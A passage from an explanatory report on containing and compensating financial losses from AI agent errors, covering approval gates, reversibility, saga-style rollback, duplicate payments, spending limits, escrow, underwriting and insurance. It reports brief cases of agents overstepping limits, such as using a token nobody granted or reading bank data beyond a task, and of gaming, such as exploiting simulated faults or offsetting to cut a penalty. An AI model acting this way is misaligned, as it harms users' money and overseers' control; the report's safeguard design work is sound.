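Every approval gate relies on someone reading the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but a person who approves that often is likely to miss a request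 that should be refused.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this as a problem of allocating limited attention. A reviewer can read every request when there are five a day, but will approve a harmful one when there are 500. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

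Sorting by reversibility could keep the number of approvals low. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval for about four. But nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, and an agent that mainly sends payments would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. The number of approvals also depends on the threshold. In the replayed runs without an attack, a gate that required approval for everything from R2 upwards would have paused more than a fifth of all actions.

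*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that gives a reason for caution about any sorting scheme. Its 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. Salerno and colleagues report that the advance rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

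Clearer approval requests might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. A request to approve a payment should give the amount, the recipient, whether the user has paid them before, and how long the user has to get the money back. IMDA also advises organisations to track how often people reject requests and how quickly they answer, which could reveal reviewers who approve everything within two seconds, probably without reading it.

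### When the label is wrong

Labeling an action as harder to undo than it is wastes someone's time, but labeling it as too easy to undo can lose money before anyone has a chance to object. Labels also go out of date, such as when a hotel stops giving refunds. POLAR has a similar weakness. If the author of its list forgets to record that an action is irreversible, the gate may still find a partial remedy and let the action through.

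Careful people also disagree about how to classify the same action. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, so no engineer approves them, although a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Waghmare and Sufi would put changes to passwords and access in R3 and ask for approval every time. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but that doesn't undo a payment someone made while they had it, so the stricter label is safer for an agent that handles money.

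### Actions that are reversible only one at a time

Suppose a user keeps two copies of the key to a crypto wallet. An agent tidying up files deletes one copy, which can be restored from the other. If it then deletes the second copy, the user permanently loses access to the money. Both deletions would be R1 if they were labeled in advance. Anthropic's estimate has the same limitation, because the researchers judged each action separately and could not see how actions combined.

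The gate should therefore classify each action just before the agent takes it, based on the current state. POLAR moves toward this by using the current database, but its score doesn't reflect how losses add up across steps. A plan with ten compensating steps that each score 0.855 also scores 0.855 overall, even if the user pays a fee at every step. The software adds up the losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed. A deployer should also set a limit on the total loss.

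### Reversible actions with large consequences

An action that is easy to reverse can still cause severe harm. Suppose an agent cancels a user's home insurance on Friday, and the insurer reinstates it on Monday at the same price. The cancellation was easy to reverse, but if a pipe burst on Saturday, the user has to pay for the damage. Similarly, a wrongly raised payment limit is easy to lower, but the payments the agent made in the meantime may be permanent.

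The opposite mistake is to treat every irreversible action as serious. An agent that buys 200 pieces of data through x402 at one cent each makes 200 irreversible payments totaling $2. Under the suggested policy for R4, a person would have to approve each one.

A deployer should therefore score severity separately, as Dayos does. Dayos rates each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. For payments, severity depends mostly on the amount. A deployer could let the agent make irreversible payments of up to five cents each and $2 a day in total, and require approval for any payment that would exceed either limit. The agent could then buy all 200 pieces of data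 without interrupting anyone, and could lose at most $2 a day this way.

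## Building agents that can repair what they did

Some wrong actions will get past any approval gate, so a deployer also needs a way to undo them. Database engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s, when a long computing task could fail halfway and leave its records inconsistent. Much recent work on AI agents adapts their methods, but these work less well for money because prices can move between the mistake and the repair.

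### Sagas and compensating actions

When a bank moves money between two accounts in one database, it normally uses a single transaction, so either both balances change or neither does. The database locks both records until the transaction finishes. If a task took hours, these locks would hold up every other transaction that needed the same records. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long task into a chain of short transactions and pairing each with a compensating action that offsets its effect. If a transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed ones, starting with the most recent.

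Suppose a British company orders a machine from an American supplier for $40,000 now and $60,000 in three months. It tells its agent to convert £80,000 into dollars, put $60,000 into a bond fund, and pay the supplier the other $40,000. The first two steps work, but the payment fails because the supplier has gone out of business. The company no longer needs dollars, so the agent reverses the first two steps. By then the fund has fallen and the pound has risen.

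| Step | What happens | What the company holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converts £80,000 at $1.25 to the pound | $100,000 |
| 2 | Buys 600 fund units at $100 | $40,000 and 600 units |
| 3 | The $40,000 payment fails | $40,000 and 600 units |
| Undo 2 | Sells 600 units at $98 | $98,800 |
| Undo 1 | Converts $98,800 at $1.28 to the pound | £77,187.50 |

The agent has reversed both completed steps, but the company is £2,812.50 short before fees. The exchange rate accounts for £1,875 and the fund for £937.50. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted that a compensating action might not restore the exact earlier state. In their kind of database, the difference was often harmless.

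Nobody necessarily owes the company the £2,812.50. If the agent did what it was told, the shortfall is a bad outcome and not an error. If the payment failed because the agent used the wrong account number, the agent should correct the number and pay again rather than reverse everything, because the company still wants the machine. Garcia-Molina and Salem called this forward recovery, and a deployer should decide in advance which failures call for it.

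A different order would also have reduced the shortfall. The agent could have converted £32,000, paid the supplier, and only then converted and invested the rest. When the payment failed, it would have had just $40,000 to change back, at a loss of £750. If the investment had failed instead, the agent could have retried it later without undoing the payment.

### Compensating without erasing what came later

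Other people may use an account between the mistake and the repair. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), by Henry Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz, defines when compensation is sound in such cases. Suppose the wrong step runs, followed by later transactions that depend on it, and the compensating action runs at some point after the wrong step. The compensation is sound if the database ends in the same state as it would if only the later transactions had run. Compensation is sound, for example, when the compensating action and the later transactions give the same result in either order.

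Suppose an account holds £1,000, an agent wrongly adds £500, and the customer then pays £300 in rent. Subtracting £500 leaves £700, which is what the account would have held without the error. Restoring the saved balance of £1,000 would wrongly give the customer back the £300 spent on rent. But subtracting the original error isn't always enough. If the bank had added 2% interest instead of the customer paying rent, the account would have grown to £1,530, and subtracting £500 would leave £1,030. The account would have held £1,020 without the error, so the repair must also take back £10 of interest.

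Restoring a saved copy is meant to bring back the prior balance, while the 1990 criterion requires something close to the position the customer would have been in if the agent had not acted. The criterion is narrower than the legal version because it treats the later transactions as fixed, without considering whether the customer would have made different ones. The currency example fails even this narrower test, because the company would still have had £80,000 without the three steps.

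Waghmare and Sufi used text files to test the danger of saved copies. After an agent's edit, they sometimes added an edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. The result was the same for all four versions of each file.

| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Worked | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
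| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Worked | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Worked | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file alone |

In all eight tests where someone else had also done work, restoring the saved file erased that work. In a database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table erased that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the old version would not have revealed the loss. In another test, an instruction to undo the latest change to a project removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place. These were small, prepared examples without simultaneous edits, so they don't show how often such losses happen.

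An agent told to "reverse the last payment" could make the same mistake, so the instruction should identify the specific payment. For settings, the safest method in these tests was a conditional reversal, which restores the old value only if the setting hasn't changed since the agent set it. If an agent wrongly raised a payment limit from $500 to $5,000 and the user has since set it to $2,000, the reversal should leave the limit at $2,000 and alert a person.

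Finding everything that needs reversing is harder when one task touches several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every system it uses. Software could then reverse only that task's changes, restoring saved versions where they exist and taking compensating actions elsewhere. The software must not undo the work of another agent running at the same time.

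### What recent systems can undo

Few agents can do much of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the cycle of storing, using and correcting that information.

A repair depends on an accurate record of what the agent has already done. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. The system keeps a log outside the AI models and a map of which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and train bookings that depended on the flight. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems, none involving money. In one, a traffic accident disrupted the drive to a wedding, and DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent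 that loses track like this might try to cancel a payment it never made. But the tests compared example schedules and gave no success rates, so they are weak evidence that SagaLLM solves the problem.

There is better evidence that undoing a failed attempt helps with the next one. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud computing services:

1. An agent saves the current state and its severity score, which is based on alerts, missed service targets and unhealthy machines.
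2. It tries a repair of up to 20 commands, while no other agent can change anything.
3. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay.
4. If the score is worse, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Using GPT-4o, it solved nine of 13 test problems, compared with three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt and two when it had a single attempt. On a second set it solved nine of 18, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected component, whereas real faults often come back.

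If a deployer copies this design for trading, the severity score should count departures from the user's instruction, such as 900 shares that nobody ordered, rather than use the account balance. A system that used the balance would sell a properly chosen investment whenever its price fell.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restored the agent's own history as well as its files. Each time the model makes a decision, their system saves both. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point and continue with a note about what went wrong. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, and then removed one part at a time:

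| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| History restored, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files restored, but not history | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's history without its files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then had a false picture of the files it was working on. When the full system was tested, the agent received feedback after each attempt on which requirement it had failed, which a payment agent may not get. The full system restored only files in the agent's workspace and couldn't undo requests to outside services.

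The note matters because a restored agent may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

But a note can mislead the agent if it describes a situation that no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits notes to general lessons and a history of past attempts, leaving out claims about the current state. A payment agent could keep the lesson that a supplier rejects payments without an invoice number, but it should look up the account balance again. This method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three sets of tasks.

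### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Returning a payment agent to a checkpoint restores its history but not the bank's records. The version of AgentRewind that restored history without files had a similar mismatch, though a payment agent can also lose money.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that pays Bob $500, crashes while confirming the receipt, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. With no record of the payment, it pays again under a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob gets $1,000 in total. In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so accidental restarts would cause duplicates less often. They also found reports of related problems, such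 as repeated tool calls, for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

Conventional software prevents duplicates by attaching a unique identifier to each request. If the server receives the same identifier again, it doesn't repeat the action. But an AI agent that rewrites its request from scratch when it retries may invent a new identifier, and the server would then repeat the action.

A payment can also go through without the agent hearing about it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, simulated this by letting a server carry out a request and then losing its confirmation. They used two small open models. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered properly from a lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. These are the results for three of the tasks:

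| Task | Recovered by retrying | Recovered with a unique identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wire transfer | 65% | 100% |
| Subscription renewal | 40% | 100% |
| Service agreement renewal | 0% | 0% |

The identifier didn't help with the service agreement because the server never checked it. Only three of the 12 tasks in the main test had servers that checked identifiers. A deployer should therefore ask its bank or payment company whether it checks identifiers and how long it stores them.

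Keeping a log on the agent's side raised the success rate only slightly, from 42.8% with plain retries to 43.9%, because the log couldn't show whether the server had acted. After an unclear result, the agent should check the payment's status before trying again, and ask a person if it can't determine the status.

Ordinary code, not the AI model, should create the identifier and save it outside the checkpoint before sending the payment. The code should base the identifier on details that stay the same on a second attempt, such as the invoice number and the instalment. An identifier based on the wording of the request could change with each attempt, and one based only on the amount and recipient could block next month's rent as a duplicate.

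For servers that don't check identifiers, Zheng and colleagues propose a separate log of irreversible actions. After a restart, a small AI model would compare each new request with the log. If the request repeats an earlier payment, the software would return the old response without paying again. If the amount or recipient has changed, it would block the request until there was an explicit decision to start a new course of action. The log would also catch attempts to reuse a one-time approval, which can reappear when an agent returns to a checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this system, and the model might treat two genuine $500 invoices from the same supplier as one payment sent twice.

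Other tests suggest that the choice of recovery method matters most when an action can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026), a study of transactions for agents, compared full transactional handling with a method that replays work from checkpoints. On web-browsing tasks with a low fault rate, the checkpoint method did almost as well, at 68% against 73%. In a harsher test that included an irreversible confirmation, the checkpoint method resent the confirmation, and only 25% of its runs were clean, compared with 65% for transactional handling. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) measured how five agent frameworks behave when they resume, and released a repair that works where they save and load checkpoints.

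### Design choices for money

Scheduling a payment in advance gives people time to notice a mistake, just as moving a file to a backup volume does when the alternative is deleting it. If a bill is due on Thursday, the agent can schedule the payment on Monday and tell the user, who then has until Wednesday to cancel. The delay does almost no harm when the bill isn't urgent. Delay doesn't suit trades, because the price may change in the meantime, but a deployer can still delay withdrawals from the trading account so that the proceeds of a mistaken sale remain available.

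A spending limit caps the loss from errors that nobody notices in time. For an agent with an hourly limit:

largest loss = hourly limit × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent can spend $500 an hour and a person checks it every eight hours, the agent could lose $4,000 between checks. To keep the loss below $1,000, the deployer could lower the limit to under $125 an hour or have someone check more often than every two hours. The bank or the payment software should enforce the limit, because the agent may ignore a limit in its instructions. The running total must also be stored outside the agent's checkpoints, because otherwise each restart would let the agent spend the full limit again.

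An agent can send large payments to new recipients in stages. If it owes a new supplier $10,000, it could send $10 first and release the rest once the supplier confirms, through contact details the company already had, that the money arrived. The bank's acceptance of the payment isn't enough, since banks also accept payments to the wrong account. If Lobstar Wilde had sent 1% of its tokens first and someone had checked before releasing the rest, the mistake would have put only that 1% at risk.

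Deployers can also try a new version of an agent on a few accounts first. A deployer with 1,000 customer accounts could run it on 20 of them for a week and compare its trades with the customers' instructions.

Finally, the agent's software should extend the minimum record described earlier to include what a correct action would have been when the agent acted. SagaLLM's logs include the alternatives its agents considered. For an investment, the record could name the fund the agent chose, the funds it rejected, and the price of each, so that the deployer could calculate a loss without rerunning the agent. The prices should come directly from the exchange or broker. Saving them with every order takes little effort, and it may be impossible to reconstruct the choice a year later.

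### What the agent should be trying to restore

An agent that aims at the wrong target can do harm while appearing to repair it. Krakovna and colleagues described one version of this problem in 2018, in research on side effects, which are changes an agent makes that its task didn't call for. A common idea was to reduce the agent's reward for moving the world away from a baseline:

total reward = task reward − penalty × distance from the baseline

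If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work. In one example, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so once the agent has collected the reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The researchers called this offsetting.

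The same thing can happen with money. Suppose a user with $2,000 asks an agent to claim a $300 refund for a cancelled flight. The agent earns 10 points for getting the refund and loses one point for every $100 by which the balance differs from the baseline, which is the $2,000 the user would have if the agent did nothing. The agent scores 10 − 3, or 7 points, if it leaves the refund in the account, but 10 if it gets the refund and then gives the $300 away.

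Krakovna and colleagues avoided offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of doing nothing from the start. Once the refund has arrived, doing nothing leaves $2,300, so giving the money away now costs 3 points. But in this simple scoring scheme, the change also discourages genuine repair. If the agent sends $300 to the wrong person, doing nothing afterwards leaves $1,700. Getting the money back moves the balance away from that baseline, so it costs points too. (Krakovna and colleagues used a more complex measure of distance, based on which situations the agent could still reach.)

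A better baseline for repair is what the account would hold if the agent had carried out the instruction properly. That is $2,300 in the refund example and $2,000 after the wrong payment. As when measuring harm, the baseline should come from the user's recorded instruction.

Written instructions can cause a similar problem even without scoring. An agent told to "put the account back as it was this morning" might cancel the rent payment along with the mistaken transfer. A safer instruction is "Recover the $300 sent to the wrong person at 10:15, and change nothing else."

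### Who should authorise a repair

A repair is a new action that can also go wrong, and it may need powers the agent doesn't have. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent should hold only the powers shared by every person and agent in the chain that delegated the task to it. Under this rule, an agent that may buy shares but not sell them still may not sell shares it bought by mistake. The PocketOS deletion shows why this matters, since the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

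The deployer should therefore arrange narrow repair powers in advance, such as permission to sell only shares bought by mistake, and only within a day of the purchase. Who should approve a particular repair depends mainly on whose money it puts at risk:

| Repair | Example | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the agent's own action before it takes effect | Stopping a scheduled payment sent to the wrong recipient | The agent can act alone, then tell the user |
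| Changing the user's investments or spending their money | Selling 900 unwanted shares | The user or, if they can't be reached in time, the deployer under a rule they agreed to earlier |
| Spending the deployer's money | Buying replacement shares before the price rises | A person at the deployer |
| Taking money from someone else | Debiting an account that received a mistaken payment | The recipient, unless a contract, the law or a court allows it |

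The last row applies even when the deployer controls the recipient's account, as Bithumb did, because the recipient may have a right to keep the money.

Stopping an agent and reversing what it did are separate decisions. Tallam's design treats calling in a person and rolling back an action as different responses. An agent should be able to stop and ask for help at any time. In the method Yu and colleagues tested, the agent can only request a rollback, and a separate reviewer decides whether to carry it out. That reviewer is also an AI model and may miss the same errors as the agent, so it should base its decision on the bank's records when a repair involves money.

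An agent also needs a limit on how many times it attempts a repair. STRATUS could retry up to nine times, which is reasonable in a simulated cloud service where undoing a failed attempt is free. But each attempt to correct a currency trade costs money. If converting £80,000 into dollars and back costs 0.5%, nine round trips would cost about £3,500. After one failed repair, an agent that handles money should normally stop and let a person decide what to do next.

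## Setting money aside before the agent acts

A user can prove that an agent's error cost them $4,000, win in court, and still collect almost nothing. One way to avoid this is to set aside money to cover such losses before the agent starts work, while the user can still refuse to hand over their own money.

### Why a valid claim may go unpaid

The deployer may be insolvent, and an error that harms many users at once is the kind most likely to bankrupt it. Suppose a start-up's agent costs 1,000 users $2,000 each, so the company owes them $2 million. If it has $300,000 left after paying its secured lenders, each user gets $300, even if there are no other creditors.

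The contract may also cap damages, for example at a year's fees, as the OpenAI and Anthropic terms described earlier did. For a user who pays $20 a month, that limits the claim to $240. A fairer cap would be the most the agent could spend before someone stopped it.

Legislatures could impose caps too. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) discusses capping the damages owed by AI developers that pass outside audits. Developers would know the most they could owe and still have some reason to be careful. In another version, customers who chose the agent could not sue its developer, but outsiders still could. Most of the users in this report would then have a claim only against the deployer.

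Even a deployer with insurance may be unable to pay, because many policies now exclude losses from AI. If the agent is an orphan, with no identifiable person behind it, the victim has nobody to sue.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for holding and releasing money while an agent works. Its authors come from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia, Stanford and two companies with a more direct interest in agents' payments: t54.ai, a start-up that publishes the standard's code, and Virtuals ACP, which has its own system for transactions between agents. The paper states that the views are the authors' own.

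ARS treats a task differently depending on what the user could lose. If an agent writes a report, for example, the user risks only the fee, so a vault holds the fee in escrow and releases it to the deployer only after an evaluator accepts the work.

Escrow can't protect the user's capital in a currency exchange or a trade, because the agent needs the money before anyone can check the result. For these tasks, ARS adds collateral, which is money the deployer puts up and can lose if the agent fails. It also adds optional underwriting, in which another firm charges the user a premium and promises to repay a covered loss.

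Hua and colleagues illustrate the process with a user called Andy, who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. **Request.** Andy's assistant, which is also an AI agent, sends the task to a currency service and offers a fee of $0.50.
2. **Negotiation.** The service asks for $2, and Andy's side accepts. Both sign a hash of the agreement, which sets out the task, the test for success and the deadlines. Every later step must refer to this hash, so neither side can substitute different terms.
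3. **Fee escrow.** Andy's side locks the $2 in a vault.
4. **Underwriting.** The service asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter wants a $0.20 premium from Andy and $1 of collateral from the service, and both pay.
5. **Release.** Andy's assistant approves the release of the $10, and so does either Andy or the underwriter.
6. **Execution.** The service exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt.
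7. **Evaluation.** An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement and records a pass or a fail. The system then settles the fee, the collateral and any claim, and closes the job.

Now suppose that the service instead sends the $10 to the wrong account, and that the policy covers the full amount.

| | The exchange succeeds | The $10 goes to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of $2 | The service receives it | Andy gets it back |
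| Collateral of $1 | The service gets it back | It goes towards Andy's $10 |
| Premium of $0.20 | The underwriter keeps it | The underwriter keeps it |
| Andy | Has his Canadian dollars, for $2.20 in charges | Has his $10 back, less the $0.20 premium |
| Underwriter | Gains $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

The underwriter never pays more than the policy limit, so Andy would bear any loss above it. If he refuses to pay the premium, or the service refuses to post collateral, the job stops unless Andy accepts the whole risk.

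The weakness of the fifth step is that Andy's assistant and the underwriter can release his money without asking him again. If the assistant misread his original instruction, the underwriter will see only an agreement that looks normal. Hua and colleagues suggest that AP2, the system of signed mandates described earlier, could first establish what the user authorised, and ARS would then handle the money.

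Hua told Fortune that user protection under ARS is "deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*), but this is true only of the settlement rules once the evaluator has decided. The user still relies on the evaluator to be right and on the underwriter to have the money.

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. Half of the jobs involved less than about $55, and a few involved far more. A failure cost the user the whole amount. The average chance of failure was 15%, which was not meant to match real failure rates.

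The underwriter asked for almost no collateral on jobs it considered safe and nearly the full amount on risky ones. It set the premium with this formula:

premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading is an extra charge for the underwriter's costs, capital and profit. Users estimated the risk from 100 past jobs and bought cover if their expected loss was more than the premium. Deployers agreed to post negligible collateral 90% of the time, but agreed to post the full amount only 10% of the time. If a deployer refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time and otherwise cancelled.

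With no loading, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. The underwriter made money with a loading of 100%, but users chose cover for 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter did best at a loading of 60%, finishing with $9,431.

Collateral involved a similar trade-off. Failures fell by about 31% when the requirement began at low levels of risk and rose gradually, compared with 7% when it began at higher levels and rose steeply. But collateral prevents failures partly by stopping jobs, and at these failure rates most of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded.

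The figures for users' losses overstate the benefit to users because they leave out the premiums users paid and assume the underwriter never stops paying claims. Users' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter missed most of the real risks, charged too little and attracted many customers. An underwriter that missed every risk and raised no false alarms ended $67,483 in debt. It kept paying claims in the simulation, but a real underwriter would have failed and left its customers with unpaid claims.

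### Premiums, and failures that share a cause

Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of losing a user $4,000 in a year. The fair premium, which just covers the average loss, is 0.005 × $4,000, or $20. With a 25% loading, the user pays $25. If the deployer posts $1,000 of collateral, the underwriter has $3,000 at risk, and the premium falls to $18.75.

The 0.5% is hard to estimate. If the true figure is 1%, an underwriter charging $25 without collateral loses an average of $15 on every customer. Insurers normally estimate such figures from past claims, but agents change too quickly for that to work well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends also using scores from performance tests.

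The arithmetic also depends on agents failing largely independently of one another. An underwriter with 10,000 customers paying $25 each collects $250,000 a year and expects 50 claims, costing $200,000 in total. If the failures are independent, it will pay out more than it collects in only about one year in 25.

Now suppose all 10,000 agents run the same model, and there is a 0.5% chance each year of a faulty update that makes every one of them lose $4,000. Each user's risk and the average cost stay the same. But the underwriter pays nothing in most years and $40 million in a bad one, which is 160 years of premiums. It can pay that only if investors commit to supplying most of the money. If they charge 5% a year for that commitment, the premium has to rise from $25 to about $210. A rule requiring the underwriter to hold enough money to cover its losses in 99 years out of 100 wouldn't help,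 because the bad year comes only once in 200 years on average.

The ARS simulation can't show this danger because it drew each failure independently. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models are behind more than 80% of deployments, so real failures may well be linked. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and called this concentration the clearest new problem for insurers.

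Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's provider, at least for now. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. The advice makes sense for an insurer, but it would remove cover just when thousands of users lose money at once and deployers are most likely to go bankrupt. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, or government support.

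An underwriter can also limit how much cover it sells for any one model. If the 10,000 agents were divided equally among four models with unrelated faults, a single faulty update would cost $10 million instead of $40 million, but the chance of a year with at least one faulty update would rise to about 2%.

### What a payout restores

ARS leaves the calculation of losses to each agreement. In the simulation, a covered user got back the money the agent had lost. This restores the user's prior balance, but not always the position they would have been in if the agent had acted correctly. Suppose an agent loses $4,000 that it should have put into a fund, and the user is later paid back $4,000. The user ends up $320 short if the fund rose 8% before the payout, or $320 ahead if it fell 8%.

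A sum fixed in advance is quick to pay and easy to price, and nobody has to prove what the user would have done. These are large advantages when the loss is $50 and an expert would cost $500. For bigger investments, the agreement could name the fund and set the payout at the fund's price on the day of payment, up to a limit. The underwriter would then bear the risk of a rising market and charge for it. Alternatively, the scheme could pay the fixed sum at once and let the user claim the rest from the deployer.

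### Insurance and its exclusions

For years, ordinary business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI. That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main exclusion, CG 40 47, applies to injury and damage "arising out of" a broadly defined group of AI systems that can produce text or code, which would include most of the agents discussed here. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes about how broadly the exclusions apply.

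*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that five large insurers, including Chubb and AIG, had filed by April to use the ISO exclusions or their own versions. By midyear, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions across 49 states.

These numbers overstate the effect on purely financial claims. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A payment to the wrong account usually involves none of these, so the general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid anyway. Errors-and-omissions policies matter more for agents because they cover financial losses from professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through those policies too.

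Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent wasting money through access its deployer gave it may not count as one. Some insurers may also decide that costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed fall outside cyber cover.

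A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one that went on sale to small American businesses in November. The policy can apply when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and may cover direct losses from the resulting transactions. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval records and pays some invoices twice. A supplier then goes into liquidation, so the business can't get all its money back.

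Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means that state regulators have not approved its terms and that a state guarantee fund usually wouldn't pay customers' claims if the insurer failed. Buyers should also read the policy itself, not just the advertising. Leung and colleagues warn that their comparison records what insurers say publicly about their cover, which may differ from what the insurers would pay.

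Liability insurance is also limited because it pays users only what the deployer legally owes them. If the contract caps the deployer's liability at $240, the insurer normally owes no more than $240, however large the policy is.

### Guarantees and no-fault funds

A company can promise refunds without requiring the user to prove a legal claim. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* says the company will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express proof of what the customer wanted. The company announced this in April 2026 as a future service, while agent registration was still under development.

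Such a promise would help when an agent buys the wrong size or colour, or buys from the wrong merchant. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists these as possible errors, and chargebacks often don't cover them. As worded, though, the promise applies to charges, so like a chargeback it would not make up for a missed sale.

A small deployer's guarantee is worth much less, because the deployer may go bankrupt before it pays. It can make the guarantee more credible by putting money in a trust that its other creditors can't reach. If it has 10,000 users, each with a 0.5% chance of losing $4,000 in a given year, and the failures are independent, about $270,000 would cover the year's claims in 99 years out of 100. If all the agents shared a fault, the money would run out after 67 claims.

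No-fault funds pay victims even when nobody was careless. Haykel points to the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s, and to an oil spill fund that compensates victims when the polluter can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A fund like the one for oil spills would suit agents whose deployers are bankrupt or can't be found, and it would still leave solvent deployers with a reason to be careful.

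Haykel also warns that nobody has enough data on agents' losses to set contributions accurately, and that the safest firms may leave if joining is voluntary. Suppose safe agents cost the fund $10 per user, risky ones cost $50, and the fund charges every firm $30 per user. The makers of safe agents would have good reason to leave, and the fund would then have to charge the remaining firms $50.

Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for financial agents that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. The minimum would keep administrative costs down, but it would exclude the small losses that users are least likely to sue over. A better pilot might accept small claims and have deployers report them in batches. Even a no-fault fund must decide whether the agent made an error, because otherwise it would refund every investment that fell in value.

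### Carelessness, false claims and disputes

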